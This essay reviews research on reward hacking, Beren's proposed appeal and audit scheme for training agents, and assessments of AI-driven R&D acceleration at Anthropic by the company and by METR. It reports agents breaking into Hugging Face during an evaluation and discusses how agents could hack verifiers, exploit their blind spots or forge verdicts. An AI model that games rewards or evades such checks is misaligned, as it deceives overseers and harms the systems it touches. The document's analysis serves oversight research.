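*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that better evaluators can reduce reward hacking but never eliminate it. The paper adapts 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks an employer can't easily measure to tasks it can.

In the model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity. It behaves as if quality i had the weight

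w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

where wᵢ is the quality's real importance and rᵢ is the reward for it, which is zero if the evaluation leaves it out. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the real goal. An unrewarded quality keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its importance, while every rewarded quality keeps more. The agent therefore gives the unrewarded qualities too little effort.

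Suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, but the evaluation rewards only clarity, with r = 1. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of effort is 50–50.

| λ | Effort on clarity | Effort on accuracy | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The loss is inevitable in this model, but it may be tiny. The proof also relies on the assumption that the first bit of effort on each quality is extremely valuable. Without that assumption, the ideal agent and the actual agent might both put all their effort into the same quality, and there would be no loss.

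The paper ranks qualities by D = w̃/w, the agent's weight on a quality divided by its importance, and wrongly claims that a higher D always attracts more effort when all qualities are equally easy to produce. Suppose accuracy has an importance and reward of 10, while formatting has an importance of 1 and a reward of 2. With λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 10 for accuracy and 1.5 for formatting, so D is 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for formatting. The agent still spends more effort on accuracy because its weight is higher.

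The paper also claims that a quality gets too much effort whenever its reward exceeds its importance, but it can get too little if the evaluation rewards another quality far more. For example, if three equally important qualities (each with w = 1) have rewards of 1.5, 10 and 0, then with λ = 0.5 and the same square-root rule, the first gets about 5% of the effort instead of its ideal third.

A more basic problem is how the paper counts what an evaluation covers. The designer's goal in the model is one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly. Yet the paper argues that a single overall score provides only one dimension of feedback and therefore leaves nearly everything uncontrolled. The evaluation has to respond to each quality by the right amount, which is hard, but it doesn't have to report each one separately.

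The claim of inevitability also depends on how many ways the agent can behave. The model lets effort vary continuously, whereas the harmless proxies described by Skalse and colleagues are guaranteed to exist only when the set of behaviours is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in their theorem, requiring that the behaviours not all lie on one line when plotted by how often each visits each state and takes each action. If they do, a reward can only preserve the order of the behaviours, reverse it or make them all equal. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good proxy without already knowing a lot about the goal.

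*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* also argues that test coverage falls as an agent gains tools. If every tool and every pair of tools needs one test, ten tools require 55 tests (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and fifty tools require 1,275. If designers write five tests per tool, they cover 91% of the required tests with ten tools but only 20% with fifty. SpecBench's programs, whose features often worked separately but failed together, fit this pattern.

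But many pairs of tools may interact in ways that hardly matter, and one realistic test can exercise several pairs at once. The proof shows that coverage falls, but not that total harm must rise as a result. The paper proposes giving the same model more tools and measuring the unrewarded qualities of its work, which would test the prediction directly.

### Appeals, confessions and random audits

An evaluation may not need to be perfect if cheating on it is much harder than doing the work. In an August 2026 blog post, Beren proposes training models within something like a legal system, with appeals, higher judges and audits. He calls the proposal speculative and reports no experiment.

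He draws on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. By his account, the agents appear to have had an impossible task, a verifier that couldn't detect that it was impossible, and no way to object. An appeal would give an agent in that position a legitimate alternative to cheating, and the designers would learn that the test was broken.

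The agent would have to support its appeal with easily checked evidence, for example that a necessary file was missing, and state the probability p that the appeal would succeed. Training would penalise the squared error of this estimate (the Brier score), which is (p − 1)² if the appeal succeeded and p² if it failed. An agent with a 20% chance of success would expect a penalty of 0.16 for stating 20% but 0.65 for stating 90%, so it would have no reason to exaggerate. Beren also suggests testing agents on tasks that designers know to be impossible, since an agent could otherwise avoid the penalty by never appealing.

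After a task, the agent would report any cheating while a verifier searched for it independently. The reward for an honest report would be separate from the reward for the task. If the agent and the verifier disagreed, a more powerful verifier would examine the evidence, and the hardest cases would go to a person. Verifiers would keep an archive of past hacks and use it to write new tests.

Auditors would choose some tasks at random, because the agent and verifier might both report that nothing was wrong. If auditors checked 1% of tasks and recognised every hack they saw, they would almost certainly catch at least one of 1,000 hacks, but they would have only an 18% chance of catching any if there were 20.

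Such audits would be better at revealing a common hack than at deterring it. In the earlier example of self-assigned grades, a hack earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.2. If auditors caught 1% of hacks, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 79 to make hacking less rewarding on average than honest work.

Beren acknowledges that the most powerful verifier can also be wrong, and that all the verifiers may share a blind spot. Training a model to predict which hacks a verifier will miss could teach the model where that verifier is weak. The arrangement also doesn't protect against an agent that breaks into the computers running it and forges the verdicts.

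### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

The same questions apply to an AI company that uses its models to develop their successors. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude models do. The company and its models together resemble a self-modifying system, though people still supervise the changes.

The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, where Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

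Anthropic calls the index a prototype and says in its September post that its own models made the ratings. The models worked from Slack messages and other internal documents. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* the company's view that other laboratories could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

The rating models come from the same family as the models they rate, and may use the same criteria for what counts as leading. Claude may also have written some of the records, and an agent that describes its own contribution in detail could seem to lead more of the work than one that leaves a brief note. There is no evidence that Claude has manipulated the index, but the ratings could be skewed without any attempt to manipulate them. Outside raters could check for this by judging a sample of the February and August tasks without knowing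 the dates or Claude's ratings.

Even an accurate index would measure who did the work, not how much faster the company was progressing. If AI reduced the time for 26% of the work to zero and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be higher because AI can also speed up tasks that people lead, or lower because AI's own share still needs supervision.

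This helps explain how the rise to 26% could fit with a system card from the same September in which Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from that month, gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### METR's check and what Anthropic withheld

An outside check of the speed of progress followed in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided non-public data, including results from unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff. The work took 11 weeks.

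METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

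METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with the September card, although its range allows for a much larger effect.

Employees gave a far higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey revealed little about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

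Benchmark scores are closer to an outcome than staff opinions or shares of work, but they are still a proxy. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better.

METR could reach its own conclusions, but the public can't fully check them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included analysis of what might slow further progress. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement on some of the most important questions.

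METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so the outside review differed from the company's assessment on an important point.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other companies accelerate too. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators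 with access comparable to its employees'.
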